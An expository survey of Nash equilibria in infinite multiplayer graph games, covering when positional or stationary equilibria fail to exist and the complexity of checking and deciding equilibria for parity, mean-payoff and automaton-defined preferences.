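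Suppose $a$ always passes to $b$, $c$ to $d$, and $e$ to $f$. Then $b$, $d$ and $f$ must each pass the token back, or it would move on and they would lose. But then $a$ loses and could win by passing to $f$, who would pass the token on to $e$. The remaining case, in which two of $a$, $c$ and $e$ pass to the same neighbour, fails similarly. If all six instead toss a coin each time, the token travels around the whole circle with probability 1, so $a$, $c$ and $e$ win, and none of the others can stop this alone.

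The paper leaves open whether positional equilibria always exist when all players have reachability objectives, or when all have safety objectives.

For more complicated Muller objectives, even stationary equilibria may not exist. In a two-player example from the same paper, Player 1 always sends the token to Player 2 through $a$ or $b$, and Player 2 sends it back through $c$ or $d$. If each player eventually sticks to one route, Player 1 wins with $a$ and $c$ or with $b$ and $d$, and Player 2 wins with the other two combinations. If only one player sticks to a route, that player wins. If neither does, both lose.

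When both players have a fixed route, the loser gains by switching to the other route. When one or both randomise, a randomising player loses and could win by choosing the right fixed route. So there is no stationary equilibrium, but there is an equilibrium in which each player uses one bit of memory. Each player remembers the opponent's last route and answers with the route that beats it. The token then passes through $a$, $d$, $b$ and $c$ in turn forever, and both players lose. Neither can win by changing strategy, because the other keeps answering correctly.

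### Games with more than two results

So far, each player has either won or lost. If players instead rank several endings, positional equilibria can fail to exist even in very small games. *A three-person chess-like game without Nash equilibria* (Boros, Gurvich and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with seven vertices, three of which are ends. Player 1 owns the start $s$ and can move to $p$ or $r$. Player 2 owns $p$, with moves to $a_1$ and $q$, and also owns $q$, with moves to $a_2$ and $r$. Player 3 owns $r$, with moves to $a_3$ and $q$. The game ends at $a_1$, $a_2$ or $a_3$. Otherwise, the token moves back and forth between $q$ and $r$ forever.

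| Player | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | $a_2$ and infinite play (in either order), then $a_1$, then $a_3$ |
| 2 | $a_3$, $a_1$, $a_2$, infinite play |
| 3 | $a_1$ and infinite play (in either order), then $a_3$, then $a_2$ |

Suppose a positional equilibrium has Player 3 always moving from $r$ to $a_3$. If Player 1 moves to $p$, Player 2 will take the token through $q$ and $r$ to reach $a_3$. If Player 1 moves to $r$, the result is $a_3$, Player 1's worst outcome, so Player 1 would switch to $p$ unless that also led to $a_3$. In both cases Player 2's strategy must be to move from $p$ to $q$ and from $q$ to $r$. But then Player 3 gains by moving from $r$ to $q$, since play becomes infinite.

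Now suppose Player 3 always moves from $r$ to $q$. If Player 1 moves to $r$, Player 2 prefers ending at $a_2$ to playing forever. Ending at $a_2$ is Player 3's worst result, so Player 3 would do better to move to $a_3$. If Player 1 moves to $p$, Player 2 takes $a_1$, the best result still available. Player 1 then gains by moving to $r$ instead, which leads to $a_2$ or infinite play. So no positional equilibrium exists. Boros and colleagues prove that there is no stationary equilibrium either, for any payoffs with these rankings.

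One bit of memory for Player 3 again fixes this. Player 1 moves to $p$ and Player 2 moves to $a_1$. If the token reaches $r$ directly from $s$, Player 3 moves to $a_3$, which punishes Player 1. If it arrives from $q$, Player 3 sends it back, which leaves Player 2 with only $a_2$ or infinite play. No player therefore gains by deviating.

Some restrictions on these games guarantee a positional equilibrium. Boros, Gurvich and Makino (2025), in *On Nash Equilibria in Play-Once and Terminal Deterministic Graphical Games*, recall that two-player games always have one. They prove the same for any number of players if each owns only one vertex, unlike Player 2 in the game above, who owns two. They also prove it for games with at most three ends in which every player likes infinite play least.

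Even two-player mean-payoff games can lack a positional equilibrium. Gurvich (1988) constructed such a game in *A stochastic game with complete information and without equilibrium situations in pure stationary strategies* by extending a $3 \times 3$ table of payoffs to infinite play. The players' interests in this game are not opposed, so it does not contradict positional determinacy. By the follow-and-punish argument, the game still has an equilibrium in which each player uses at most $N + 2$ memory states.

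Gurvich and Oudalov (2014) constructed a three-player shortest-path game with positive costs that has no positional equilibrium. Gurvich (2021), in *On Nash-solvability of finite n-person shortest path games; bi-shortest path conjecture*, conjectured that two-player games of this kind always have one, and restated the conjecture in terms of two lists of paths. One list contains Player 2's cheapest path to the target against each positional strategy of Player 1, and the other contains Player 1's cheapest path against each positional strategy of Player 2. The conjecture is that some path always appears on both lists. Such a path is the outcome of a positional equilibrium, because each player is taking the cheapest path that the other's strategy allows.

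## How hard is it to check whether a given strategy profile is an equilibrium?

Checking a profile means searching for a profitable deviation. If all the strategies are positional, the search takes polynomial time for every objective in the first section's table. The same is true if a single memory machine, written out in full, implements everyone's strategy. If each player has a separate machine, the problem is PSPACE-complete, even though separate machines can describe the same strategies as a single one.

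### Positional profiles

The input is a game, a starting vertex $v_0$ and a positional profile, which picks one outgoing edge at every vertex. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Follow the chosen edges from $v_0$ until a vertex repeats. This gives the outcome, a lasso with at most $|V|$ positions, and with it every player's payoff.
2. For each player $i$, delete the unchosen edges at the other players' vertices and keep all of $i$'s own edges. Now only $i$ has choices left.
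3. Compute the best payoff that $i$ can get from $v_0$ in this one-player game.
4. Compare it with $i$'s payoff from step 1. The profile is an equilibrium exactly if no player can do better.

The infinite paths that remain after step 2 are exactly the plays that $i$ can bring about while the others keep their strategies. Some of these paths follow no regular pattern, so the search also covers deviations that need infinite memory. (Allowing only positional deviations changes the problem, as a later section explains.)

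Step 3 depends on the objective:

| Objective | What the deviator needs | Routine |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | A reachable target | Breadth-first search |
| Büchi | A reachable target that lies on a cycle | Split the graph into strongly connected components |
| Parity | A reachable cycle whose largest priority is even | For each even $p$, delete the vertices with priority above $p$ and look for a component with a cycle and a vertex of priority $p$ |
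| Mean payoff | The reachable cycle with the highest mean | Karp's formula, with the signs of the rewards reversed |

Each routine runs in polynomial time, and the algorithm uses it at most once per player.

A mean-payoff game with two vertices illustrates the check. Player 1 owns $a$, Player 2 owns $b$, and the token starts at $a$. At each step, the owner of the token's current vertex keeps it there or moves it to the other vertex. The rewards, Player 1's first, are $(1,0)$ for staying at $a$, $(0,3)$ for going from $a$ to $b$, $(4,0)$ for going from $b$ to $a$, and $(0,2)$ for staying at $b$.

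Suppose both players always move. The token goes back and forth between $a$ and $b$, giving Player 1 a mean payoff of 2 and Player 2 a mean payoff of 1.5. To check Player 1, we delete the loop at $b$. The remaining cycles are the loop at $a$, with mean 1, and the round trip, with mean 2, so Player 1 cannot do better. To check Player 2, we delete the loop at $a$. For Player 2, the round trip has mean 1.5 and the loop at $b$ has mean 2, so Player 2 gains by staying at $b$, and the profile is not an equilibrium.

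The other three profiles are just as quick to check:

| Player 1 at $a$ | Player 2 at $b$ | Payoffs | Player 1's best | Player 2's best | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moves | moves | 2 and 1.5 | 2 | 2 | no |
| moves | stays | 0 and 2 | 1 | 2 | no |
| stays | moves | 1 and 0 | 2 | 0 | no |
| stays | stays | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |

### One machine for everybody

A shared machine reads every vertex and gives its owner's next move. The follow-and-punish machine of the previous section is an example, since all players run it. To check such a profile, we run the four steps on the product of the arena and the machine. We keep only the edge that the machine prescribes at the other players' vertices, and all edges at $i$'s vertices. A machine written out in full has an entry for each vertex of the product, so the check takes polynomial time in the length of the input.

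In the six-vertex game of the previous section, a profile with the outcome $v_0 v_1 t$ is not an equilibrium if Player 3 always moves from $w$ to $t_1$, because the search for Player 1 finds the path $v_0 w t_1$. If Player 3 uses the two-state machine instead, the profile is an equilibrium, because the searches for Players 1 and 2 find no path to their targets and Player 3 already wins.

Brice and colleagues combine the steps into a single search of what they call a deviation game. Each path in this game tracks two plays at once, one in which every player follows the machine and one in which some player deviates. The path has two payoffs, one for Adam and one for Eve. Adam's is the deviating player's payoff in the first play, and Eve's is that player's payoff in the second. The profile is not an equilibrium exactly when Eve's payoff is higher than Adam's on some path.

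For mean payoff, this turns the check into a search for a cycle with negative total weight, where each edge's weight is Adam's reward minus Eve's. Bellman–Ford, a standard shortest-path algorithm, finds such cycles without computing any player's best payoff.

The deviation game also works for machines that leave some moves open, as a protocol might. The check must then establish whether every profile the machine allows is an equilibrium, and there can be infinitely many. Brice and colleagues show that this still takes polynomial time for parity, mean-payoff and discounted-sum objectives, and for players who want to reach a target as early as possible. In energy games, where a player loses if their running total of rewards ever drops below zero, checking a single profile for a Nash equilibrium also takes polynomial time, but checking a machine with open moves is coNP-complete.

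### A separate machine for each player

Suppose each of $n$ players has a two-state machine. The input contains only $2n$ states, but a shared machine that plays the same profile may need $2^n$. Even the first step of the algorithm, following the outcome, can then take exponentially many moves.

Together, the players' machines can count in binary. The arena has a start $s$, a vertex $v_i$ for each player $i$, and an end $e$. The token always moves from $s$ to $v_1$. Player $i$'s machine stores one bit, initially 0, and flips it at every visit to $v_i$. If the bit was 0 before the flip, the player sends the token back to $s$. If it was 1, the player sends the token on to $v_{i+1}$, or to $e$ if $i = n$.

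Each trip from $s$ adds one to the binary number that the bits form, with Player 1 holding the lowest digit. The token reaches $e$ when the number overflows, after $3 \cdot 2^n - 2$ moves. With thirty players, the arena has 32 vertices and the token takes 3,221,225,470 moves to reach $e$.

Following this play takes a long time but little space. A checker only has to store the current vertex and the current state of each machine, which in the example takes thirty bits plus the name of a vertex. Each such combination is a vertex of the product, but the checker can compute the next one from the machines as needed, without writing down the whole product.

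This gives a polynomial-space algorithm for the whole check. Let $N$ be the number of vertices in the product, which has only polynomially many digits. For parity objectives the algorithm works as follows:

1. Simulate the profile for $N$ moves, counting them in binary. The play is now on its cycle.
2. Store the current combination and continue until it recurs, recording the largest priority for each player along the way. This determines who wins.
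3. For each losing player $i$, guess a path move by move. The other players' machines determine their moves, and the algorithm guesses $i$'s.
4. At some point within $N$ moves, store the current combination. Keep guessing for at most $N$ more moves until it recurs, and record the largest priority since it was stored. If that priority is even, $i$ has a profitable deviation.

The bounds of $N$ suffice because, if $i$ can win at all, the product contains a path to a suitable cycle, and neither the path nor the cycle repeats a vertex. For reachability, the algorithm only needs to guess a path to the target. For mean payoff, it adds up the rewards on the cycle and compares averages. The totals can be exponentially large, but they have only polynomially many digits.

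The algorithm is allowed to guess because Walter Savitch proved in 1970 that any problem solvable in polynomial space with guessing is also solvable in polynomial space without it. Checking a profile given as separate machines is therefore in PSPACE.

### Why polynomial time is probably out of reach

We can prove PSPACE-hardness by reduction from the problem of deciding whether the finite automata in a given list all accept some common word, which Dexter Kozen proved PSPACE-complete in 1977. Given automata $A_1, \dots, A_k$, we construct a game with one player for each automaton and one extra player, the deviator.

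The deviator owns the start $s$ and one vertex for each letter, and wants to reach a target $t$. In the profile, the deviator goes from $s$ to a dead end and loses. The deviator could instead move among the letter vertices, spelling a word of any length, and then go to a row of gates $g_1, \dots, g_k$. Going straight from $s$ to the gates spells the empty word. Player $j$ owns $g_j$ and can send the token to the next gate, or to $t$ if $g_j$ is the last gate. Player $j$ can also send it to the dead end.

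Player $j$'s machine is the automaton $A_j$. It changes state at the letter vertices and ignores all others, so by the time the token arrives at $g_j$, it has read the whole word. If it is in an accepting state, Player $j$ lets the token pass, and otherwise sends it to the dead end. These players lose on every play, so they have no reason to deviate. The deviator can reach $t$ exactly if all the automata accept the same word. The profile is therefore an equilibrium exactly if no such word exists. (PSPACE is closed under swapping yes and no answers, so this proves hardness.)

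The deviation can be extremely long. Suppose there is only one letter, and the automata accept the words whose length is one less than a multiple of 2, of 3, of 5 and so on, up to the tenth prime number, 29. The ten machines have 129 states in total and the arena has 14 vertices. The shortest word that they all accept has

$$2 \cdot 3 \cdot 5 \cdot 7 \cdot 11 \cdot 13 \cdot 17 \cdot 19 \cdot 23 \cdot 29 - 1 = 6{,}469{,}693{,}229$$

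letters, and a machine that spells it and then leaves needs at least that many states. A written-out deviation is therefore not a short certificate for a no answer, as it would be in a positional profile.

*Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* (Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues, 2015) uses a similar idea to show that a different problem, constrained existence, is PSPACE-hard when automata define the objectives. One player controls every vertex and spells a word, and an automaton defines each other player's objective. An equilibrium in which everybody wins then exists if and only if all the automata accept a common word.

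Bruyère and Raskin prove that profile checking is PSPACE-hard by simulating a Turing machine that may use only the tape cells its input occupies. Each cell has a player whose memory state is the cell's symbol. The current vertex records the machine's state and head position. The player for the cell at that position updates the symbol and moves the token to the next vertex.

One more player decides at the start whether to let the simulation run, and gains from it only if the Turing machine accepts. This player has just one alternative, so the only difficulty is determining where the other players' machines would take the token.

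Simultaneous moves and chance can make the check even harder. According to *The Verification Problem for the Subgame Perfect Equilibrium and the Nash Equilibrium* (2025), checking a Nash equilibrium in such games is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, even when the games have a finite horizon.

### Preferences described by automata

Bruyère and Raskin's result holds for a much broader class of games than those with parity objectives. In their model, each player $i$ has a preference relation $\prec_i$, specified by a deterministic parity automaton $\mathcal{A}_i$. The automaton reads two plays $x$ and $y$ one pair of vertices at a time and accepts exactly if player $i$ prefers $y$ to $x$. They call such a relation $\omega$-automatic. A profile with outcome $x$ is a Nash equilibrium if no player $i$ can deviate to a play $y$ with $x \prec_i y$.

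For a player who wants to reach a target as early as possible, an automaton with three states is enough. It stays in its initial state until $x$ or $y$ reaches the target. It then moves permanently to an accepting state if $y$ arrived first, or to a rejecting state if $x$ arrived first or both arrived together.

Automata of this kind can express every $\omega$-regular objective, combinations of objectives ranked by importance, and some discounted sums. The relation does not have to be transitive, so a player might prefer $y$ to $x$, $z$ to $y$ and $x$ to $z$. However, Suguman Bansal, Swarat Chaudhuri and Moshe Vardi proved that no such automaton can compare long-run averages, so the model does not cover mean payoff.

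Bruyère and Raskin gave bounds for four problems, and later results improved three of them:

| Problem | Input besides the game | Bound in 2025 | Bound now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile checking | A machine for each player | PSPACE-complete | the same |
| Outcome checking | A lasso | In NP and coNP, at least as hard as parity games | Equivalent to solving parity games, hence in P |
| Existence | Nothing | Doubly exponential in the number of players, PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-complete |
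| Constrained existence | A lasso for each player | Doubly exponential in the numbers of players and priorities, PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-complete |

Profile checking works much like the polynomial-space search above, except that the preference automaton has to read the outcome and the deviation together. The algorithm therefore generates both plays at the same time. It looks for a pair that $\mathcal{A}_i$ accepts, in which the first play is the outcome of the profile and the second is consistent with the machines of every player except $i$.

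In outcome checking, we feed the given lasso $\pi$ to each player's automaton $\mathcal{A}_i$ as its first play. The resulting automaton has at most $|\mathcal{A}_i| \cdot |\pi|$ states and reads only the deviation. Combining it with the arena gives a parity game between player $i$ and all the others, which the others win if $\mathcal{A}_i$ rejects. The lasso is the outcome of an equilibrium if and only if, for every player $i$, the others win this game from each position of $\pi$ at which $i$ moves. Bruyère and Raskin also show how to turn any parity game into an outcome-checking question, so the two problems are equally hard, up to a polynomial translation. Lu and colleagues' algorithm for mean-payoff games also solves parity games in polynomial time, so outcome checking is in P.

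Outcome checking is probably easier than profile checking, even though its input contains less information about what the players do. The input must list the lasso in full, whereas in profile checking a few small machines can describe a lasso with billions of positions. In outcome checking, the other players can also punish a deviation with any strategy that works, so an algorithm does not have to predict what particular machines would do.

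Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is harder because the algorithm also has to find the outcome. Bruyère and Raskin turn this problem into a game in which a prover builds a play edge by edge, and a challenger can deviate on behalf of any player. A single prover could respond to a deviation by changing the rest of the original play so that the deviation looked unprofitable. They therefore use two provers. One builds the original play without seeing whether the challenger has deviated, and the other sees everything and plays for the coalition against the deviator.

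The algorithm then removes the hidden information, which makes the game exponentially larger. The construction also proves that if an equilibrium exists, there is one in which every player uses finite memory.

*An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2026) avoids the exponential growth by using an alternating automaton, which can guess a move or check several moves in parallel. The automaton reads a candidate play and simulates every deviation from it. At the deviating player's vertices it branches to all possible moves, and at the other players' vertices it guesses the punishing move. Because the automaton takes the candidate play as input, the play cannot change in response to a deviation.

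The automaton has polynomially many states, on the order of $|V|^2 \cdot |\mathcal{A}_i|$ for each player $i$. An algorithm can decide in polynomial space whether such an automaton accepts any play, so the existence problem is in PSPACE, with or without constraints.

PSPACE-hardness already holds with one player, for whom an equilibrium is a play that no other play beats. Bruyère and Raskin prove this with a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, which accepts a word if at least one of its runs on the word is accepting. They define a relation in which $y$ beats $x$ if $y$ spells out an accepting run on the word $x$. A word is unbeaten exactly if the automaton rejects it, and deciding whether a nondeterministic Büchi automaton rejects at least one word is PSPACE-complete.

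The complexity depends on how the preferences are described, as it does for memory machines. *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations* (Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues, 2026) considers players with finitely many possible payoffs and uses a separate automaton for each payoff. Constrained existence of Nash equilibria is EXPTIME-complete in this setting, but PSPACE-complete for any fixed number of payoffs per player. Merging the automata into a single preference automaton multiplies their sizes, so the result can be exponentially larger than the input.

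### Strategies with infinite memory

A strategy that needs infinite memory has no memory machine, so an algorithm can only check it if it has some other finite description, such as a computer program. For example, the strategy from the game with two averages, which stays at each vertex one step longer every round, is easy to write as a program with a few counters.

But if strategies can be given as arbitrary programs, checking a profile is undecidable, even in the three-vertex game from the first section. Suppose Player 1's strategy is to stay at $a$ forever. If the token reaches $b$ after $k$ turns at $a$, Player 2 runs some fixed program $P$ for $k$ steps. If $P$ has stopped by then, Player 2 stays at $b$ forever, which pays both players 1. Otherwise Player 2 moves to $c$, which pays both 0. If $P$ ever stops, Player 1 gains by waiting long enough and then going to $b$. The profile is an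 equilibrium exactly if $P$ never stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

Player 2's strategy in this example always needs only finite memory. If $P$ never stops, the strategy always moves to $c$, so it is positional. If $P$ stops after $T$ steps, a machine that counts to $T$ can play it. An algorithm could easily check the profile if it were given the right machine, but it cannot compute that machine from $P$.

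Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues found a problem in which infinite memory is necessary. A leader announces a strategy, and the other players settle on a Nash equilibrium among themselves. The leader wants every such equilibrium to produce a play that the leader prefers to a given lasso. If the leader's strategy is a memory machine, checking whether it achieves this is PSPACE-complete.

Whether the leader has a suitable strategy is undecidable, even with a single follower. In the proof, the leader can succeed only by choosing a strategy that leaves the follower without a best reply, so there is no equilibrium. No algorithm can even confirm all the yes answers. If a finite machine were always enough for the leader, an algorithm could confirm every yes answer by checking all machines one by one until it found a suitable one. So in some games the leader has a suitable strategy but needs infinite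 memory to play it.

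## How can finding an equilibrium be in NP if the equilibrium needs large memory?

A certificate for constrained existence only has to describe the play that the equilibrium produces and prove that the other players could punish anyone who left that play. It does not have to contain the equilibrium itself, so it can be short even if no memory machine can play the equilibrium.

In the two-vertex arena from the game with two averages, the loop at $a$ has weight $(2,0)$, the loop at $b$ has weight $(0,2)$, and the edges between the vertices have weight $(0,0)$. Suppose Player 2 owns $a$, Player 1 owns $b$, and each weight lists Player 1's reward first. Each player then earns a reward only when the other takes a loop, which gives the looping player nothing. Suppose also that the bounds require a mean payoff of at least 1 for both players. No finite memory achieves this, because the play must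 stay at each vertex for longer and longer, but the certificate fits in two lines.

### Which plays are equilibrium outcomes

Büchi, co-Büchi, parity, Rabin, Streett and Muller objectives ignore finite beginnings, and so does mean payoff. Adding or removing a finite piece at the start of a play never changes the payoff. For such objectives, a play $\pi$ is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium exactly when

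$$\mathrm{val}_i(v) \le \mu_i(\pi) \quad \text{for every vertex } v \text{ on } \pi, \text{ where } i \text{ is the owner of } v.$$

At every point in an equilibrium play, the player whose turn it is cannot guarantee more against all the others than the play already gives that player. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Infinite Multiplayer Games* (Ummels, 2008) proved a version of this for win-or-lose objectives, and *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) proved one for mean payoff.

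For one direction, suppose a Nash equilibrium produces $\pi$, but $\pi$ visits a vertex $v$ whose owner $i$ has $\mathrm{val}_i(v) > \mu_i(\pi)$. Player $i$ can follow the equilibrium until the token reaches $v$, then switch to a strategy that guarantees more than $\mu_i(\pi)$ from there. The moves before $v$ do not affect the payoff, so this deviation is profitable, contradicting the assumption that the strategies form an equilibrium.

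For the other direction, suppose the inequality holds all along $\pi$. The players use the follow-and-punish construction with $\pi$ as the agreed play. If player $i$ leaves $\pi$ at $v$ by moving to $w$, the others hold $i$ to $\mathrm{val}_i(w)$. Since $i$ chooses the move at $v$, $\mathrm{val}_i(v)$ is the highest value among the successors of $v$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{val}_i(w) \le \mathrm{val}_i(v) \le \mu_i(\pi).$$

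Player $i$ gains nothing by deviating from $\pi$. If $\pi$ is not a lasso, the players need infinite memory to follow it, but the same argument applies.

In the game of favours, Player 2 can hold Player 1 to a payoff of 0 by always leaving $a$, and Player 1 can hold Player 2 to 0 by always leaving $b$. So all coalition values are 0. No payoff is below 0, so every play of this game is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, including the play with ever longer stays that gives both players 1.

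Whether a play satisfies a reachability objective can depend on its finite beginning, because a player who has reached a target has won for good. The condition still works if $\mu_i(\pi)$ is the payoff of the whole play. Winners satisfy it automatically. Losers never reach a target, so at each vertex they face the same game as if play had started there. For safety objectives, the condition applies to a player who visits a forbidden vertex only up to the first such vertex, because that player has then lost whatever happens next.

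### A certificate for parity games

For parity objectives, the certificate has three parts:

1. A list of winners and losers that meets the bounds.
2. A strongly connected set $U$ of vertices that the play will visit forever, and a path from the start to $U$.
3. For each loser $i$, a set $Z_i$ of vertices and a positional strategy for the other players that beats $i$ from every vertex outside $Z_i$.

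The verifier checks that the path and $U$ avoid every $Z_i$, and that visiting all of $U$ infinitely often makes the right players win. For each loser $i$, it then fixes the others' positional strategy and checks that $i$ cannot reach a winning cycle from outside $Z_i$. This guarantees that $i$'s coalition value is 0 outside $Z_i$, so the play satisfies the outcome condition, and the profile never has to be written down.

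Reachability and safety objectives depend on the finite path as well as the part that repeats. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* proves that any equilibrium outcome can be replaced by a lasso whose path and cycle each have at most $|V|^2$ positions. The lasso visits the same vertices as the original outcome, and the same ones infinitely often, so the certificate can list it in full.

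In parity games the profile itself is small too. Ummels shows that a machine with on the order of $kn$ states is enough for $k$ players and $n$ vertices, so the machine could also serve as a certificate. In Streett games, a player may need $d!$ memory states to win against an opponent, and deciding whether they can win is coNP-complete. Yet if all players have Streett objectives, $O(n^2)$ states suffice for an equilibrium, and constrained existence is in NP. The winners in an equilibrium face no opposition, because everyone follows the agreed play. Only the punishing strategies have to work against an opponent, and whoever punishes a Streett player has a Rabin objective, which needs no memory.

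With Rabin objectives, the punishers instead have a Streett objective and may need $d!$ memory states, so there may be no positional strategy to put in the certificate. Ummels notes that constrained existence is then in $\mathrm{P^{NP}}$, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can get answers to NP questions as it runs.

Since parity games are now in P, the verifier can compute from which vertices each player can win alone. The certificate only needs to list the winners, using one bit per player. Given that list, finding a suitable $U$ is a one-player Streett problem, which Allen Emerson and Chin-Laung Lei solved in polynomial time in 1985. The remaining difficulty is choosing the winners. If the bounds leave the results of $m$ players open, an algorithm can try all $2^m$ lists, which takes polynomial time for any fixed $m$.

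### Proportions of cycles for mean payoff

In a mean-payoff game, the certificate does not need to describe the play move by move, because only the proportion of time spent on each cycle matters. In the game of favours, let $p$ and $q$ be the proportions of moves spent on the loops at $a$ and $b$, and $r$ the proportion spent going back and forth. The bounds require

$$2p \ge 1, \qquad 2q \ge 1, \qquad p + q + r = 1, \qquad p, q, r \ge 0.$$

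The only solution is $p = q = \tfrac12$ and $r = 0$. This solution and the positional punishments "always leave $a$" and "always leave $b$" form the complete certificate.

In general, we introduce an unknown $f_e$ for each edge $e$, the proportion of moves that use $e$. The proportions must be non-negative and add up to 1, and at every vertex, the total on the incoming edges must equal the total on the outgoing edges. The payoff bounds are also linear inequalities, so this is a linear program, which we can solve in polynomial time.

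Any solution splits into simple cycles, which repeat no vertex. We can find them by following edges with positive proportions until a vertex repeats, subtracting as much of the resulting cycle as possible, and starting again. Each subtraction reduces the proportion of at least one edge to zero, so there are at most $|E|$ cycles.

To turn the proportions into a play, we need all the cycles to lie in one strongly connected part of the arena. The play goes through the cycles in rounds. In the first round, it repeats each cycle in proportion to its share, and in round $k$ it repeats each cycle $k$ times as often. The share of moves spent going between cycles tends to zero, as in the two-vertex arena. If the cycles have no vertex in common, as in the game of favours, the players may need infinite memory to do this.

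With upper bounds on the payoffs, a single set of proportions may not be enough. Suppose a third player who earns nothing owns both vertices of the arena, and each edge between $a$ and $b$ pays 1 to both Player 1 and Player 2. Every cycle pays Players 1 and 2 a total of 2 per move, so no single set of proportions works if the bounds require both to get exactly 0. But if each stay at a vertex is much longer than the whole play before it, both players' lower limits are 0, as in the original game.

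Ummels and Wojtczak therefore use a separate set of proportions $f^i$ for each player $i$, describing the play at the moments when $i$'s running average is close to its lower limit. The program requires, for all players $i$ and $j$,

$$\sum_e f^i_e\, r_i(e) \;\le\; \sum_e f^j_e\, r_i(e),$$

where $r_i(e)$ is $i$'s reward on edge $e$. In other words, $i$'s average is no lower at $j$'s worst moments than at $i$'s own. To realise a solution, the play follows each set of proportions in turn, in stages so long that each one outweighs everything before it.

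Finally, the verifier must check that no player gains by leaving the play. The certificate gives a threshold $z_i$ for each player $i$, and the verifier deletes every vertex where the owner's coalition value is above the owner's threshold. It then looks for a play through the remaining vertices that gives each player $i$ a payoff of at least $z_i$ and stays within the bounds, solving one linear program for each strongly connected component that the token can reach. The certificate does not need the exact payoffs. Each $z_i$ can be chosen from $i$'s lower bound and $i$'s coalition values at the different vertices, because the thresholds affect only which vertices the verifier deletes.

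Ummels and Wojtczak left open how hard the problem is for a fixed number of players. Coalition values for mean payoff can now be computed in polynomial time, and each threshold has at most $|V|+1$ candidates, so an algorithm can try all combinations. The problem is therefore in P for any fixed number of players. It is also in P for any number of players if the only non-zero rewards are at vertices that the token can never leave. The possible payoffs are then zero for everyone or the rewards at one of these final vertices, so an algorithm can try each one.

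The method depends on each vertex having a single coalition value. In energy games, what a player can guarantee also depends on their running total of rewards, which can grow without limit. Brice proves that constrained existence is undecidable for these games, although an algorithm can confirm every yes answer. With discounted sums, an algorithm can confirm every no answer, but it is unclear whether one can decide every case. Constrained existence is then at least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem, which Brice describes as a long-standing open question.

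### The results for deterministic games

This table gives the complexity of constrained existence when the moves involve no chance and the players do not randomise. The class $\mathrm{P^{NP}_{\parallel}}$ is like $\mathrm{P^{NP}}$, except that the algorithm must ask all its NP questions at once.

| Objectives | Players move in turn | Players move simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
| Büchi | P | P |
| Reachability, safety, co-Büchi | NP-complete | NP-complete |
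| Mean payoff | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Parity | NP-complete | $\mathrm{P^{NP}_{\parallel}}$-complete |
| Streett | NP-complete | $\mathrm{P^{NP}_{\parallel}}$-hard, in PSPACE |
| Rabin | in $\mathrm{P^{NP}}$ | $\mathrm{P^{NP}_{\parallel}}$-complete |
| Muller, list of colour sets | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Ummels proved the results for turn-based Büchi, co-Büchi, parity and Streett games, and Ummels and Wojtczak proved both results for mean payoff. The results for reachability and safety, and the rest of the right-hand column, come from *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games*, by Patricia Bouyer, Romain Brenguier, Nicolas Markey and Michael Ummels.

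### A reduction from satisfiability

Ummels proves NP-hardness for co-Büchi games with a reduction in which players can threaten to leave. Player 0 owns a vertex for each clause of the formula, where they pick one of the clause's literals. The token then moves to a vertex for this choice, owned by the player for the literal's variable. From there, it normally continues to the next clause, returning to the first clause after the last. But if the literal is "not $X_i$", Player $i$ can instead send the token to a sink, where it stays forever.

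Player 0 wins if the token never reaches the sink. Player $i$ wins if the token visits the vertices for the literal $X_i$ only finitely often. The question is whether there is a Nash equilibrium in which Player 0 wins.

If an assignment satisfies the formula, Player 0 always picks literals that the assignment makes true, and nobody goes to the sink. If Player $i$ loses, then Player 0 keeps picking $X_i$, so $X_i$ is true and Player 0 never picks "not $X_i$". Player $i$ therefore never gets a chance to go to the sink, and the profile is an equilibrium.

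Conversely, suppose Player 0 wins in some equilibrium, and let $X_i$ be true exactly if Player $i$ loses. The token passes through every clause infinitely often, so in each clause Player 0 picks some literal infinitely often. If that literal is $X_i$, then Player $i$ loses and $X_i$ is true. If it is "not $X_i$", Player $i$ could win by going to the sink, so Player $i$ must already win in the equilibrium, and $X_i$ is false. Every clause therefore contains a true literal.

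For a formula with the two clauses "$X_1$" and "not $X_1$", Player 0 has no choice. Player 1 loses if the token keeps going round, so Player 1 leaves for the sink at the second clause.

The same arena works for mean payoff. Player 0 gets 1 everywhere except at the sink, and Player $i$ gets 1 everywhere except at the vertices for $X_i$. The question is then whether Player 0 can get an average of 1. The equilibria in this reduction are positional, so the hardness comes from choosing who wins, not from memory.

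### Why Büchi games are easier

With Büchi objectives, a winner still wins if the play visits additional vertices infinitely often. An algorithm can therefore start with the largest possible sets of vertices and delete vertices only when necessary.

Ummels's algorithm first computes each player's winning region, the set of vertices from which that player can win against all the others. It deletes the targets of every player who has to lose according to the bounds, and splits what remains into strongly connected components. The losers in a component $C$ are the players with no target in it. They would also lose in every smaller part of $C$, so no equilibrium outcome that stays in $C$ can visit their winning regions. The algorithm deletes these regions from $C$ and repeats the procedure on the rest. If there is nothing to delete and every player who has to win has a target in $C$, the algorithm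 has found a suitable set of vertices for the play to visit infinitely often. It needs at most $|V|$ rounds.

In a three-player example, the token can go back and forth between $u$ and $v$ and between $v$ and $w$, and it can also move from $w$ to $t$, where it stays. Player 1 owns $u$ and has target $w$, Player 2 owns $v$ and has target $u$, and Player 3 owns $w$ and has target $t$. In the component $\{u,v,w\}$ only Player 3 loses, but Player 3 could win from $w$ by moving to $t$, so the algorithm deletes $w$. In the remaining component $\{u,v\}$, Player 1 loses too, but Player 1 can't force a win from anywhere, because Player 2 can avoid $w$ and Player 3 can leave it for good. Going back and forth between $u$ and $v$ is therefore an equilibrium outcome, in which only Player 2 wins.

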